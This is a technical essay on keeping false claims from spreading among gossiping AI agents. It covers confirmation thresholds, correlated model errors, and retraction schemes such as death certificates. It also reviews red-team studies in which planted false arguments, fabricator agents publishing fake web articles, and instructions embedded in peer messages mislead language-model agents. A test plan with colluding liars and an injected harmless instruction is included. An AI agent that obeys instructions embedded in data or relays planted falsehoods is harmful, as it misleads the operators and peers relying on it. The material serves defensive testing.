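Suppose 400 of the 1,000 agents use the same model and prompt, and the model mistakes a routine maintenance entry in X's log for a crash. All 400 then sign the false report in good faith. The operator set f to 10, so any 11 of their signatures are enough for every other agent to accept it. Raising f to 400 would require 401 confirmations for each claim and would exceed the 333 faulty agents that agreement without signatures can tolerate.

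The earlier panel of 31 testers has the same weakness. With 13 confirmations required, its chance of accepting a false report was 0.1%. If all 31 reach X through one network switch that is broken 1% of the time, that chance rises to at least 1%, and adding more testers behind that switch will not reduce it.

A better rule requires confirmations from more than one group of agents. The operator puts agents that share a model, prompt or data source into the same group, and accepts a claim only if at least 11 agents in each of two groups confirm it. If one group fails completely, the 10 liars can supply at most 10 confirmations in the other, so at least one comes from an agent that is neither lying nor affected by the failure. To tolerate the failure of two whole groups, the operator needs to require 11 confirmations from each of three groups.

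This works only if the groups are separate. Two groups that use different models but rely on the same status page will fail together when the page is wrong, so the operator should treat them as one group.

### Choosing different confirmers, and what they cost

For "agent X is down", the following choices help most:

- Pick testers with different owners, at random, and from a history sample or full membership list.
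- Use different kinds of evidence. One agent can ping X from another network, a second can read X's log and a third can give X a small task to finish.
- Include at least one ordinary program, because a ping does not depend on how a language model interprets a log.
- Have testers sign their findings before they see anyone else's.
- Choose models by how much their measured errors overlap, not by their names or makers.

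Giving the confirming peers different evidence should usually take priority over giving them different models. A second model that reads the same misleading log may well repeat the mistake, while even the same model may avoid it if it gets the result of a fresh ping.

One objection is that diversity can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing strong and weak judges added independent evidence but did not always produce the most accurate vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that, in mathematics competitions,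 giving copies of a model different strategies did not help, and that using a stronger model mattered far more.

When a single model is clearly better, an operator who only wants the most likely answer should probably use it. But confirmation is meant to catch the cases where that model is wrong or its owner is lying. A weaker agent can do this well if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose the second tester detects only 80% of failures and raises false alarms 5% of the time, but independently of the first. When both report X down, the probability that X is down is 94%, compared with 60% when the second tester is the stronger one that repeats the first's false alarms. However, the two confirm only 76% of real failures, instead of 90%. The operator can reduce that loss by asking a third tester whenever the first two disagree.

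A model's best partner may be another size of the same model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found that the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced combined two sizes of Qwen, one reluctant to commit and the other decisive. This arrangement improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, while the one with the most overlap improved it by 3. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers just six arrangements and two judges.

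Diversity also costs money, because every extra model needs its own contract, tests and updates, and every extra data source needs maintenance. The cheapest independent way to check whether an agent is running is to ping it from another network. Operators can save the more expensive combinations of models and data sources for claims that no simple program can test and for actions they cannot undo.

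## Testing the defences on language-model agents

A confirmation threshold protects an agent only if the agent obeys it. An ordinary program set to wait for 13 confirmations will do so, but a language-model agent may act on a single persuasive message. Several teams have measured how false claims spread among language-model agents, mostly in groups of three to seven agents.

### What changes when agents read free text

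A program that receives "agent X is down" in a fixed format can only look up what to do, but a language model is swayed by confident wording and often rewrites a message before passing it on. The original sender's signature then no longer matches the text, and two rewordings of one report can look like separate reports.

A message can also contain an instruction, such as "take over X's tasks and tell your peers to do the same". The model may follow it without considering whether X is down. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to separate commands from the data an agent reads. A threshold does not help, because the agent acts without accepting the claim.

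*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance does not apply to these agents because their output varies, their reasoning is opaque, and the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs. This growth is a serious problem, since a system designed to tolerate 10 faulty agents loses its guarantee when a harmful instruction spreads to an eleventh. Variable output matters less because the theorems already cover faulty agents that do anything, and honest agents can send matching statements if they choose them from a fixed list.

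Researchers demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) mentions three examples: Agent Smith, which compromised large numbers of agents; Prompt Infection, which spread through a whole group via its messages; and work by Ju and colleagues on manipulated knowledge. Agent Smith is the closest to gossip because its agents met in random pairs (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*).

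### Honest agents that have read something false

False claims can spread even when no agent lies. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave misleading passages to agents based on three open-weight models as they answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment. A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by no more than 6. Whether the false passage read like a rumour, propaganda or a plain statement made little difference.

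Three agents then discussed each question and voted. For comparison, three copies of the same model received the same passages but answered separately, and the majority answer was used. When only one agent had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than separate voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or all three had read it, discussion usually helped, by up to 24 points, though it helped one model much less than the others.

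A majority of three agents means that two must agree, which matches the confirmation threshold of f + 1 for one faulty agent. The threshold worked best against one misinformed agent when the others answered before hearing from it. This supports the earlier advice that testers should sign their findings before they see anyone else's. Separate answers also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), with 900 to 4,800 per question compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a discussion.

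Agents switched to a misinformed peer's answer no more often than to that of any other peer they disagreed with. But misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often, so they had more chances to change other agents' answers. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Gossip has no speaking order, but a model may still favor whichever report comes last in its prompt, so a program should shuffle the reports before the model reads them.

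A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in discussions decided by vote where all three agents had read the false passage. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The discussions used only passages that other models had judged misleading, so typical false text would probably do less damage.

### Planted falsehoods and a corrective agent

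Li and colleagues studied deliberate attacks with MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. A planning agent divided up each task and decided which agents could communicate. The agents then worked on it over several rounds, and a final agent wrote the answer. The researchers planted the false arguments in one agent's instructions, in one agent's tools or in a document store that all the agents used. Task success fell from 87% to 68%.

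Their defence, ARGUS, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds a corrective agent that works as follows:

1. Before the first round, it chooses the links that lie on the most short routes between agents.
2. It reads the messages on those links sentence by sentence and compares them with what its own model knows.
3. It rewrites statements that it considers false and records what the attacker seems to want the group to believe.
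4. Before the next round, it moves to links that are busy or carry messages similar to the suspected falsehood.

Across four models and the three kinds of attack, ARGUS raised average task success from 71% to 78%, with gains of 3.6 to 11 points depending on the model. A judge model also scored how far each final answer served the attacker's aim, from 0 to 10. When the false arguments were in one agent's instructions, ARGUS lowered this score from 4.9 to 3.5. If the corrective agent could not move between rounds, the score was 4.5. Giving the corrective agent the correct facts lowered the score only slightly further, to 3.3, so a lack of knowledge was not its main limitation.

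ARGUS would be hard to use with random gossip. 1,000 agents can form 499,500 pairs, and each round uses a new random selection of at most 1,000 of them, so no link stays important for long. The corrective agent also relies on facts that its model learned in training, which do not include whether X is running now. Rewriting a signed claim would invalidate its signature, but the agent could attach a signed objection instead.

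### When a false claim dies out

Niu and colleagues use the reproduction number R, from epidemiology, to predict whether a false claim will spread. R is the average number of agents that one believer convinces while few others have heard the claim. The claim tends to die out if R is below 1 and can keep spreading if R is above 1.

In their model, an agent has not heard the claim, has heard it but not passed it on, repeats it as true, or has rejected it and remembers why. If all the agents behave alike and each has k neighbors,

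R = qτk,

where q is the probability that an agent that hears the claim adopts it and passes it on, and τ is the average number of times a believer sends the claim over each link before being corrected. Warning agents in advance and having them check claims before relaying both reduce q, while quick corrections reduce τ.

Removing links also lowers R, but then agents have fewer peers to consult. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and wants a majority vote with its neighbors to be right 90% of the time. It needs at least 16 neighbors. With τ = 0.12, the model gives these limits:

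| Chance of adopting a false claim (q) | Neighbors that meet both goals |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | No number works |

These limits assume that the agents' errors are independent. At the error correlation of 0.42 measured for leading models, any number of votes is equivalent to at most 2.4 independent votes. Even a majority vote of three independent agents of this quality would be right only 72% of the time, so voting would probably not reach the 90% target.

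R is also an average, so some claims spread widely even when R is below 1. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted a claim as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated it. With q = 1/3 and 16 neighbors, R was 0.64, but 4.6% of the claims became outbreaks. With 30 neighbors, R was 1.2 and 19.6% of the claims became outbreaks.

The formula changes if each believer can send only a fixed number of messages, b, however many neighbors it has. Then

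R = qb,

and the number of links drops out. Gossip with a fixed fan-out fits this case. Suppose every agent that accepts a claim sends it to seven random peers and then stops. A false claim dies out, on average, only if fewer than one in seven recipients accept it. If recipients ping X before they accept "agent X is down", and 1% of them wrongly get no reply, R is only 0.07. A liar could ignore the limit and tell everyone, but only about ten of the 990 honest agents would believe it, and on average those ten would mislead fewer than one more.

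### How the shape of the network matters

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared three networks of six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. In the ring, agents heard only from those next to them; in the fully connected network, they heard from everyone; and in the scale-free network, a few agents had most of the links. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while an attacker planted false claims.

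| Network | False claims, no defence | R, no defence | False claims, with defence | R, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 0.86 | 5.2% | 0.61 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.13 | 7.3% | 0.81 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.21 | 8.6% | 0.92 |

The defence gave less weight to agents that had made false claims, checked claims against outside evidence and excluded the worst offenders. Without it, the share of false claims grew from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten, and from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve.

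The ranking of the three networks is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The rate of false claims without an attack is 1.8% in one place and 0.6% in another, and one table lists a much smaller Qwen model. Six agents are also too few for a real scale-free network, which needs many poorly connected agents around a few hubs.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small test on networks of six copies of Grok 4.3, in which each copy had two, four or five neighbors. One agent started with a false answer, and on average 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of its neighbors adopted it, which is a third of those who heard it in each network. The extra links therefore spread the answer only by letting more agents hear it. However, the design largely determined this result. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and for the false report, and in all 420 decisions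 the model chose the one with the higher score. Niu and colleagues describe the test as a check that the model follows instructions, not a measure of how easily false claims spread.

Left to keep spreading, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbors and 33% when each had either four or five. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of false memories, found that the network's shape affected how quickly claims spread and that some claims reached 96% of honest agents.

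These results differ partly because claims reached the agents in different ways. In Niu and colleagues' test, each new link gave an agent another full chance to hear the claim, until nearly every agent willing to adopt it had done so. In the false-memory study, all the agents could search the same simulated web, so a claim could reach them without passing through a neighbor. In Jamshidi's test, extra links probably had less effect because each agent had to divide its attention among more messages. Assuming every agent in the ring had two neighbors, R per link was 0.43 in the ring and 0.23 in the fully connected network.

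A good filter can make the shape of the network matter much less. Lee and colleagues tested agents on commonsense questions in three networks. With confidence-weighted voting, the fully connected agents ended with 14% accuracy, and agents in two networks with fewer links ended with 37% and 21%. With Lee and colleagues' own filtering method, accuracy was between 66% and 70% in all three networks.

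### When agents choose whom to listen to

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let 100 agents in a test system form their own network. At each step, one agent messaged another, and the receiver decided how much future communication to allow. Stronger models usually gained more influence than weaker ones. But when the agents had different roles, those told to explain answers gained more influence than those told to verify them, even when the verifiers used the stronger model.

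Zhang and Krishnamurthy then fixed the network and let claims spread for five rounds. False claims that began with central agents reached more of the network than those that began at the edge. True claims also spread better from the center. Over the five rounds, the share of correct answers rose when the more reliable agents were central and fell when they were not. Reducing the explainers' influence on the verifiers modestly improved the answers when the explainers were less capable, but made them worse when the explainers were the better agents.

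The experiment's rules encouraged this concentration, because agents that already communicated a lot were more likely to be offered as contacts. When agents choose gossip partners at random, a liar cannot gain listeners by being popular. Letting agents prefer peers with high reputations would remove this protection, so agents that use reputations to weigh claims should still choose their gossip partners at random.

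### Why verifiers helped in some tests and failed in another

Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It never improved accuracy, and it lowered the accuracy of two models on moral questions by 7 and 8 points. In Jamshidi's test, however, verification alone reduced false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%, more than either of the other two parts of the defence. All three parts together reduced them to 7.2% and used only about 10% more tokens than the undefended group.

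Becker and colleagues' verifier acted after the agents had answered, while Jamshidi's checked each claim against outside evidence in every round, and the results affected which agents the others listened to. ARGUS also acts on messages before they arrive. A check is therefore more likely to help if it brings in new evidence and comes before the receiver has decided, as a ping does.

A single verifier is also a single point of failure. When Jamshidi made the verifier err 30% of the time, 11.9% of the group's claims were false, no better than with no defence. Corrupting the verifier did more damage than corrupting one or two of the six agents. An operator should count a verifier among the agents that may be faulty and not let one verifier overrule a panel of testers.

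Mixing models gave no clear benefit in Jamshidi's test. In the undefended mixed group, 11.8% of claims were false, compared with 14.8%, 10.4% and 8.8% in groups that used only one of its three models (11.3% on average). This fits the earlier evidence that different models often make the same mistakes.

### What the experiments did not test

None of these experiments tested signed claims, and none combined random gossip with a rule requiring f + 1 confirmations:

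| Experiment | Who communicated | Closest to a confirmation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Fixed groups of 3 or 5 | Majority vote |
| Li and colleagues | A network chosen by a planning agent | None |
| Jamshidi | Fixed networks, usually of 6 | Vote weighted by each agent's record |
| Niu and colleagues | Fixed networks of 6, and 32 simulated agents | None in the spreading tests |
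| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | A network the agents formed, then kept fixed | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Fixed networks of 7 | Discarding up to f answers |

The experiments show that language models can adopt false claims from their peers, and that checking claims early can reduce this. They do not show how often 1,000 gossiping agents would accept a lie that 10 of them signed. An operator has to test the complete system to find that out. Most of the experiments also used questions that a model can try to answer from memory or by reasoning, while finding the state of X requires a fresh test.

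### A test procedure

The tests should run on a separate copy of the system whose machines the operator can switch off, so that the operator always knows which claims are true. Besides the claim "agent X is down", the tests can include the examples of malicious gossip that Khan and colleagues give: agents that exaggerate their workload to avoid tasks, drones that report hazards in the wrong place and agents that advertise skills they lack.

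1. **Run the system without defences.** Use plain gossip, where agents believe what they hear, and record the results. In a second baseline, give the testers the same evidence but let them vote without communicating, as Becker and colleagues did.
2. **Seed true and false claims in equal numbers.** For example, use 200 of each in random order, with the same wording and the same number of starting agents. Otherwise, a system that refuses every claim could look perfect.
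3. **Add the defences one at a time, then together.** Afterwards, remove each one from the full system to see whether it still contributes.
4. **Vary f and the number of liars separately.** Set the thresholds for f = 5, 10 and 20, and test each with no liars, half of f, exactly f, and slightly more than f.
5. **Let the liars collude.** They should know the rules, start the same false claim together and confirm each other's reports. In other runs, they should stay silent about true failures, send conflicting versions or flood the network. Place them at random in some runs and on X's testing panel in others.
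6. **Give honest testers a shared weakness.** Plant a misleading entry in X's log and compare testers that share a model and the log with testers that use different models, and then with testers that have different evidence.
7. **Change only the text.** Send the same claim in hesitant, confident and reworded versions. Add a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the next message with a particular word, and count how many agents obey it.

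Each run should produce four measurements:

- **False claims accepted:** the share of honest agents that act on a false claim, for example by no longer sending work to X. What an agent says it believes is not enough.
- **True claims refused:** the share of honest agents that have not acted on a true claim by a set deadline.
- **Delay:** the time from X's failure until half of the honest agents act on it, and until 95% do.
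- **Cost:** the messages, data and model tokens used per claim.

Refusals and delay deserve as much attention as false acceptances. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language-model agents had to agree on a value that an honest agent had proposed at the start, while some agents behaved maliciously. Most failures occurred because the group reached no decision, not because it chose a bad value.

As with single reports, the share of accepted claims that are true depends on how often X really fails. If agents accept 95% of true claims and 2% of false ones, that share is 98% in the test but falls to 32% if X is down in only 1% of the cases where such a claim arises. Operators should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately and recalculate the share for their own system.

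Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If no false claim succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. The 1,000 agents in one run do not count as 1,000 independent trials, because they all hear the same claim from one another.

Ordinary code can handle most of this testing by simulating the gossip, signatures and thresholds for 1,000 agents, so the operator can call language models only for the 31 testers. With 400 claims, that is about 12,400 model calls for each version of the system. The operator should also run some tests with models in all the agents that will use them, because the simulation cannot show whether an agent ignores its own threshold.

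### What the results reveal

The operator should calculate the expected results before the test. With 31 testers, 13 required confirmations and a 1% false alarm rate, independent errors would give these figures:

| Liars among the 31 testers | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 13 | 100% |

If the liars hide real failures instead, the system copes with more of them. With 15 silent liars and testers that detect 95% of failures, it would refuse only 0.7% of true claims, but with 18 it would refuse about half. A sharp rise in errors beyond f is therefore normal. Errors that appear much earlier point to a fault:

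| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| One liar is enough, after a short delay | Agents count relayed copies as confirmations |
| False claims succeed with no liars, but only when testers share a log or model | The testers' errors are not independent |
| False claims succeed more often as more agents are allowed to test X | Honest false alarms add up to the threshold |
| Agents refuse true claims even with no liars | The threshold is too high, or warnings do not reach enough testers |
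| Agents refuse true claims only when liars stay silent | Too many liars on the panel, or too few routes around them |
| Some honest agents accept a claim and others never do | Equivocation, a split network or different expiry rules |
| Confident wording raises acceptance although the evidence is the same | The language model is deciding, not the program that counts confirmations |
| Agents obey the harmless instruction | Text from peers reaches the model as commands |
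| Results are no better than when testers vote without communicating | The discussion adds cost but no useful information |
| Costs rise sharply with a few liars, but acceptance does not change | Limits on how much each agent can send are too weak |

Several faults can produce the same pattern, so the operator should change one part of the system at a time. If false claims succeed with only three liars, for example, the operator can replace the language-model testers with simple programs that ping X. If the false claims then fail, the models or their evidence were at fault. If they still succeed, the operator should next check how agents count confirmations.

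## Withdrawing a false claim that has already spread

Suppose L's false report that agent X is down has reached all 1,000 agents. One of them, B, pings X, gets an answer and deletes its copy of the claim. The next peer that compares data with B finds the entry missing and sends the claim back, because under the protocol a deleted item looks the same as one that never arrived. The ARPANET engineers had the same problem when their restarted machines picked up the bad reports again.

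### Death certificates

Demers and colleagues replaced a deleted item with a "death certificate", a timestamped record of the deletion that spreads like any other update. An agent with the certificate removes any older copy of the item that it holds or later receives.

Certificates would eventually fill agents' storage if they were never discarded. An agent could keep each one until every other agent had confirmed receiving it, but among several hundred servers there was usually one that had been out of reach for hours or days. Discarding certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days, is simpler, but a server that returns after a longer absence could revive the old item.

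Dormant certificates make it possible to wait much longer:

1. The agent that creates a certificate picks r agents at random as its keepers and lists them in it.
2. All agents store the certificate for a period τ₁, which must be long enough for it to reach everyone.
3. After that, only the keepers store it, for a further period τ₂.
4. If a keeper meets an old copy of the item, it reactivates the certificate, which then spreads to everyone again.

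For the same storage as a fixed period τ among n agents, the keepers can hold certificates for

τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) × n/r.

With 1,000 agents, four keepers, τ = 30 days and τ₁ = 15 days, this comes to about ten years. Once half of all servers have failed permanently, the chance that all r keepers of a given certificate are gone is 2^(−r), or 6% with four keepers and 0.1% with ten.

Each certificate has two timestamps. The original date determines which entries it cancels, and the second timestamp controls how long agents keep and spread it. When a keeper reactivates a certificate, it changes only the second, because changing the original date could cancel a valid newer entry. Suppose an operator deleted "agent Y can analyze images" in March and restored it in May, after repairing Y. A certificate redated to June would cancel the May entry.

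The scheme breaks down if gossip takes longer than τ₁ to reach everyone. Old copies then reactivate more and more certificates, and the extra traffic slows gossip further.

If a claim expires after five minutes, agents only need to keep its retraction until the claim would have expired, plus a small allowance for clock errors. Long-lived certificates are for claims with no natural end, such as a list of an agent's skills.

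### Who may withdraw a claim

The Xerox servers trusted one another, so any of them could issue a death certificate. If some agents may lie, a retraction needs one of two kinds of authority:

- **The origin's signature.** M can withdraw its own report by signing a retraction that contains the report's hash.
- **Confirmation by f + 1 agents.** L will never retract its own lie, so 11 other agents must be able to cancel it by signing that they tested X and got a reply.

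M's signature withdraws only M's report. If 13 of the 31 testers had confirmed that X was down, 12 confirmations remain, and the claim becomes unconfirmed again. If 20 had confirmed it, 19 remain, and the claim stands. As with the original claim, requiring 13 signatures instead of 11 allows for honest mistakes.

A retraction should also state whether the claim was wrong ("X was never down") or is merely out of date ("X is up again"). Only a wrong claim counts against M's record or undermines the conclusions about what happened at noon.

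Some protocols allow a correction only for a limited time. Once SWIM's timeout has passed, a "failed" message overrides all others, and each agent that receives it deletes the accused agent from its list (*swim for implementers*, 2022). Agents that use SWIM should therefore run a separate, stricter check before taking drastic steps, such as deleting the accused agent's data.

### A retraction can be a lie too

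Now suppose X really is down and L gossips that the warning was a mistake. Agents that believe L will resume sending work to a dead machine. Liars gain most when cancelling a claim takes less evidence than establishing it. If agents required 13 confirmations to accept a failure but only five to cancel it, ten liars would be too few to get a false claim accepted but enough to cancel every true one.

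Bitcoin's software once had an alert system that let anyone with a certain private key send warnings to the whole network and cancel earlier ones. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*, developers retired it in 2016, partly because the Japanese police might have obtained the key two years earlier. They planned to publish the key so that nobody would trust its signatures. To protect old software, they prepared a "final alert" warning that the key was compromised. No later message was supposed to be able to cancel this alert.

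Bishop (2018) revealed in *Alert key disclosure* that an attacker with the key could still cancel the final alert. The software removed any existing alerts that a new alert cancelled before checking whether an existing alert blocked the new one, so the final alert was already gone when that check ran. Fewer than 4% of Bitcoin nodes were still vulnerable at the time. The general rule is to check a retraction's authority before carrying out any part of it.

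Keeping the original evidence also helps against false corrections. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) told language-model agents that a correct component of a calculation was wrong. Agents that had kept the source material rechecked the component and gave the right total in all 24 trials with each of two models. Agents that had kept only an incomplete summary never reached the right total, whether the correction was true or false. The attack was mild because the false correction did not supply a wrong number to use instead.

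### How long agents stay wrong

Suppose an honest agent issues a correction r rounds after the false claim started, and both spread at the same speed. An agent that hears the claim T rounds after its release, and the correction T′ rounds after the correction's release, is wrong for

r + T′ − T

rounds. T and T′ have the same average, so they cancel out, and the average agent is wrong for about r rounds. In one of Demers and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 sites, an update took 12.8 rounds to reach the average site, so with r = 10 the correction would arrive there after 22.8 rounds.

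The spreading formula for push gives this picture, if agents believe both messages as soon as they hear them:

| Rounds since the claim started | Have heard the claim | Have heard the correction | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 560 | 1 | 559 |
| 14 | 981 | 16 | 965 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 214 | 786 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 560 | 440 |
| 22 | 1,000 | 881 | 119 |
| 27 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |

The number of misled agents keeps rising for about four rounds after the correction appears, because the claim is already spreading quickly while the correction is still spreading slowly. Agents that hear the correction before the claim should store it so that they can reject the claim when it arrives.

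The delay grows if agents demand more evidence for the correction than they did for the claim. Suppose they acted on a single report but want 13 testers to contradict it before they drop it. If the thirteenth test result arrives 20 rounds after the first, the average agent stays wrong for at least 30 rounds instead of 10. Lowering the threshold would help liars cancel true warnings. It is safer for agents to respond to the first signed objection by pausing anything that is hard to undo and pinging X.

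An operator who can reach every agent directly can do much better. If a correction sent in round 11 reaches all 1,000 agents at once, the average agent believes the false claim for only about 1.4 rounds, because many have not heard it by then. But whoever controls that channel can also send everyone a false correction, a risk that Bitcoin's alert key also carried.

### Conclusions that rested on the claim

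By the time the correction arrives, B may have taken over X's tasks and told other agents that the group is short of capacity. Withdrawing "agent X is down" leaves these conclusions in place. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured this effect in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) that a language model had built from 300 cancer research abstracts. Journals had retracted 61 of the papers. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of searches returned something that no longer had support. Deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted papers lowered this only to 28.0%, because most of the damage was in conclusions and summaries.

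Choudhary therefore had the model write a "receipt" for each item when creating it. A receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each supposed to be sufficient alone. The item survives if at least one set contains no withdrawn claims. For example, if the receipt for B's conclusion lists M's test as one set and E's test as another, the conclusion survives the withdrawal of M's report.

The model's receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept something that should have been removed. When the model wrote a receipt for each sentence instead, 100% were right in one test and 88% in another. Using the receipts but distrusting those for whole summaries cut the share of contaminated searches to below 1%, with almost no loss of valid results. Agents should therefore attach evidence to each statement, as the hash links in the claim record do.

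An agent may also have acted on the claim. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared ways to repair an agent after a known false memory had led it to a wrong answer. Their method traces everything that depended on the memory, keeps what has other trusted support, and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. They tested it on 150 shopping, travel and customer support cases:

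| Repair | Answer corrected | Error returned later | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had used | 34% | 43% | 4 |
| Erase all memory | 41% | 20% | 4 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77% | 12% | 10 |
| Trace dependencies and redo the relevant steps | 85% | 27% | 6 |
| Trace dependencies and redo nearly all steps | 84% | 7% | 24 |

The third column covers only cases that the repair had first corrected. Redoing more steps takes four times as many model calls, but far fewer errors return. The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 tested still had other support. No method of this kind can undo an action outside the agent's own records, such as the deletion of X's data.

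An agent can keep a record of conclusions it has revised. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, mark each memory as active, needing verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. B could then still explain why it took over X's tasks at noon without relying on the false claim again. Their method builds on truth maintenance systems, which have recorded the reasons for each belief since the 1970s. Leaving out the step that follows dependencies raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the dependencies, which a real agent would have to record itself.

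Ordinary software should apply these marks, because language models correct their own notes unreliably. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent in a simulated environment corrected a false note about which room it was in, but kept a false note about what was in a pot, even though it could see the pot was empty. The note about the room later became wrong again. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in an agent's memory and found 80% of them still there at the end of the dialogue.

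### Other claims from an exposed agent

One false alarm is no reason to discard everything M has said, since honest testers also make mistakes. Proof of misconduct, such as two conflicting claims signed under the same number, is a stronger reason, but most of L's earlier reports may still have been true. If agents treated all of them as false, they would resume sending work to machines that really are down.

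It is better to treat L's claims as unsupported. Each agent subtracts L's confirmations from its counts, including those for retractions that L helped approve. Claims that still meet their threshold stand, and the rest go back to the testers, starting with those that could do the most harm. If the same owner runs other agents, their claims should get the same review.

Withdrawing a false claim is more manageable when agents record what each stored verdict depended on. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that kept such records were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, and they made 37% fewer checks.

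### False collective memories among language-model agents

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested what happens when language-model agents have none of these records. They named their study after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory. Each trial had five honest agents and one fabricator, which promoted a false claim. The 540 claims were all about things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of a real pop group, and ranged from highly plausible to impossible.

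The fabricator first published an article on a simulated web that otherwise held only genuine background pages. Then, in each of ten rounds, every agent:

1. searched the web and read the top three results;
2. accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and sent its neighbors a short message;
3. rewrote its private memory;
4. published a supporting article if it had accepted the claim.

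The ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when asked about them without any of this. After ten rounds, the average share of honest agents that accepted a claim was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. The much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 85%, so larger models were not consistently safer. Among agents based on Qwen models, 82% accepted even impossible claims.

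In one trial, a single source came to look like several. An agent running GPT-5.5 read that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Rowan. It first answered "uncertain" because only one article mentioned the product. By the next round, two other agents had believed that article and published their own. The agent then found three articles, all originating with the fabricator, and accepted the claim. A record of each article's origin would have shown that there was still only one source.

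Most of the harm came from the shared web. With Qwen3-8B, web search alone led 85% of agents to accept the claims, compared with 27.5% for conversation alone.

The false beliefs also persisted after the fabricator stopped spreading them. In tests with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped after round 4, but its articles and the honest agents' memories remained. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance of its claims changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The trials ended at round 10, so it is unknown how much longer the beliefs would have lasted. It is also unclear how much of the persistence came from memory, because agents could still find the articles.

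Yu and colleagues then tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B, again with a fabricator that stopped after round 4:

| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently, from the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on genuine pages, from the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
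| Notice to every agent that the claim is false, before round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The notice probably worked best because it reached every agent, whereas the refuting article had to compete with the false ones for three places in the search results. Even so, more than a quarter of the agents still believed the claim at the end.

The false beliefs affected later decisions too. When Yu and colleagues asked agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, the invented item appeared in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the model and whether it searched again.

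The notice was plain text from a "platform", with no signature or evidence for the agents to check. Every claim in the study was false, so the results do not show whether a forged notice would have suppressed a true claim just as well.
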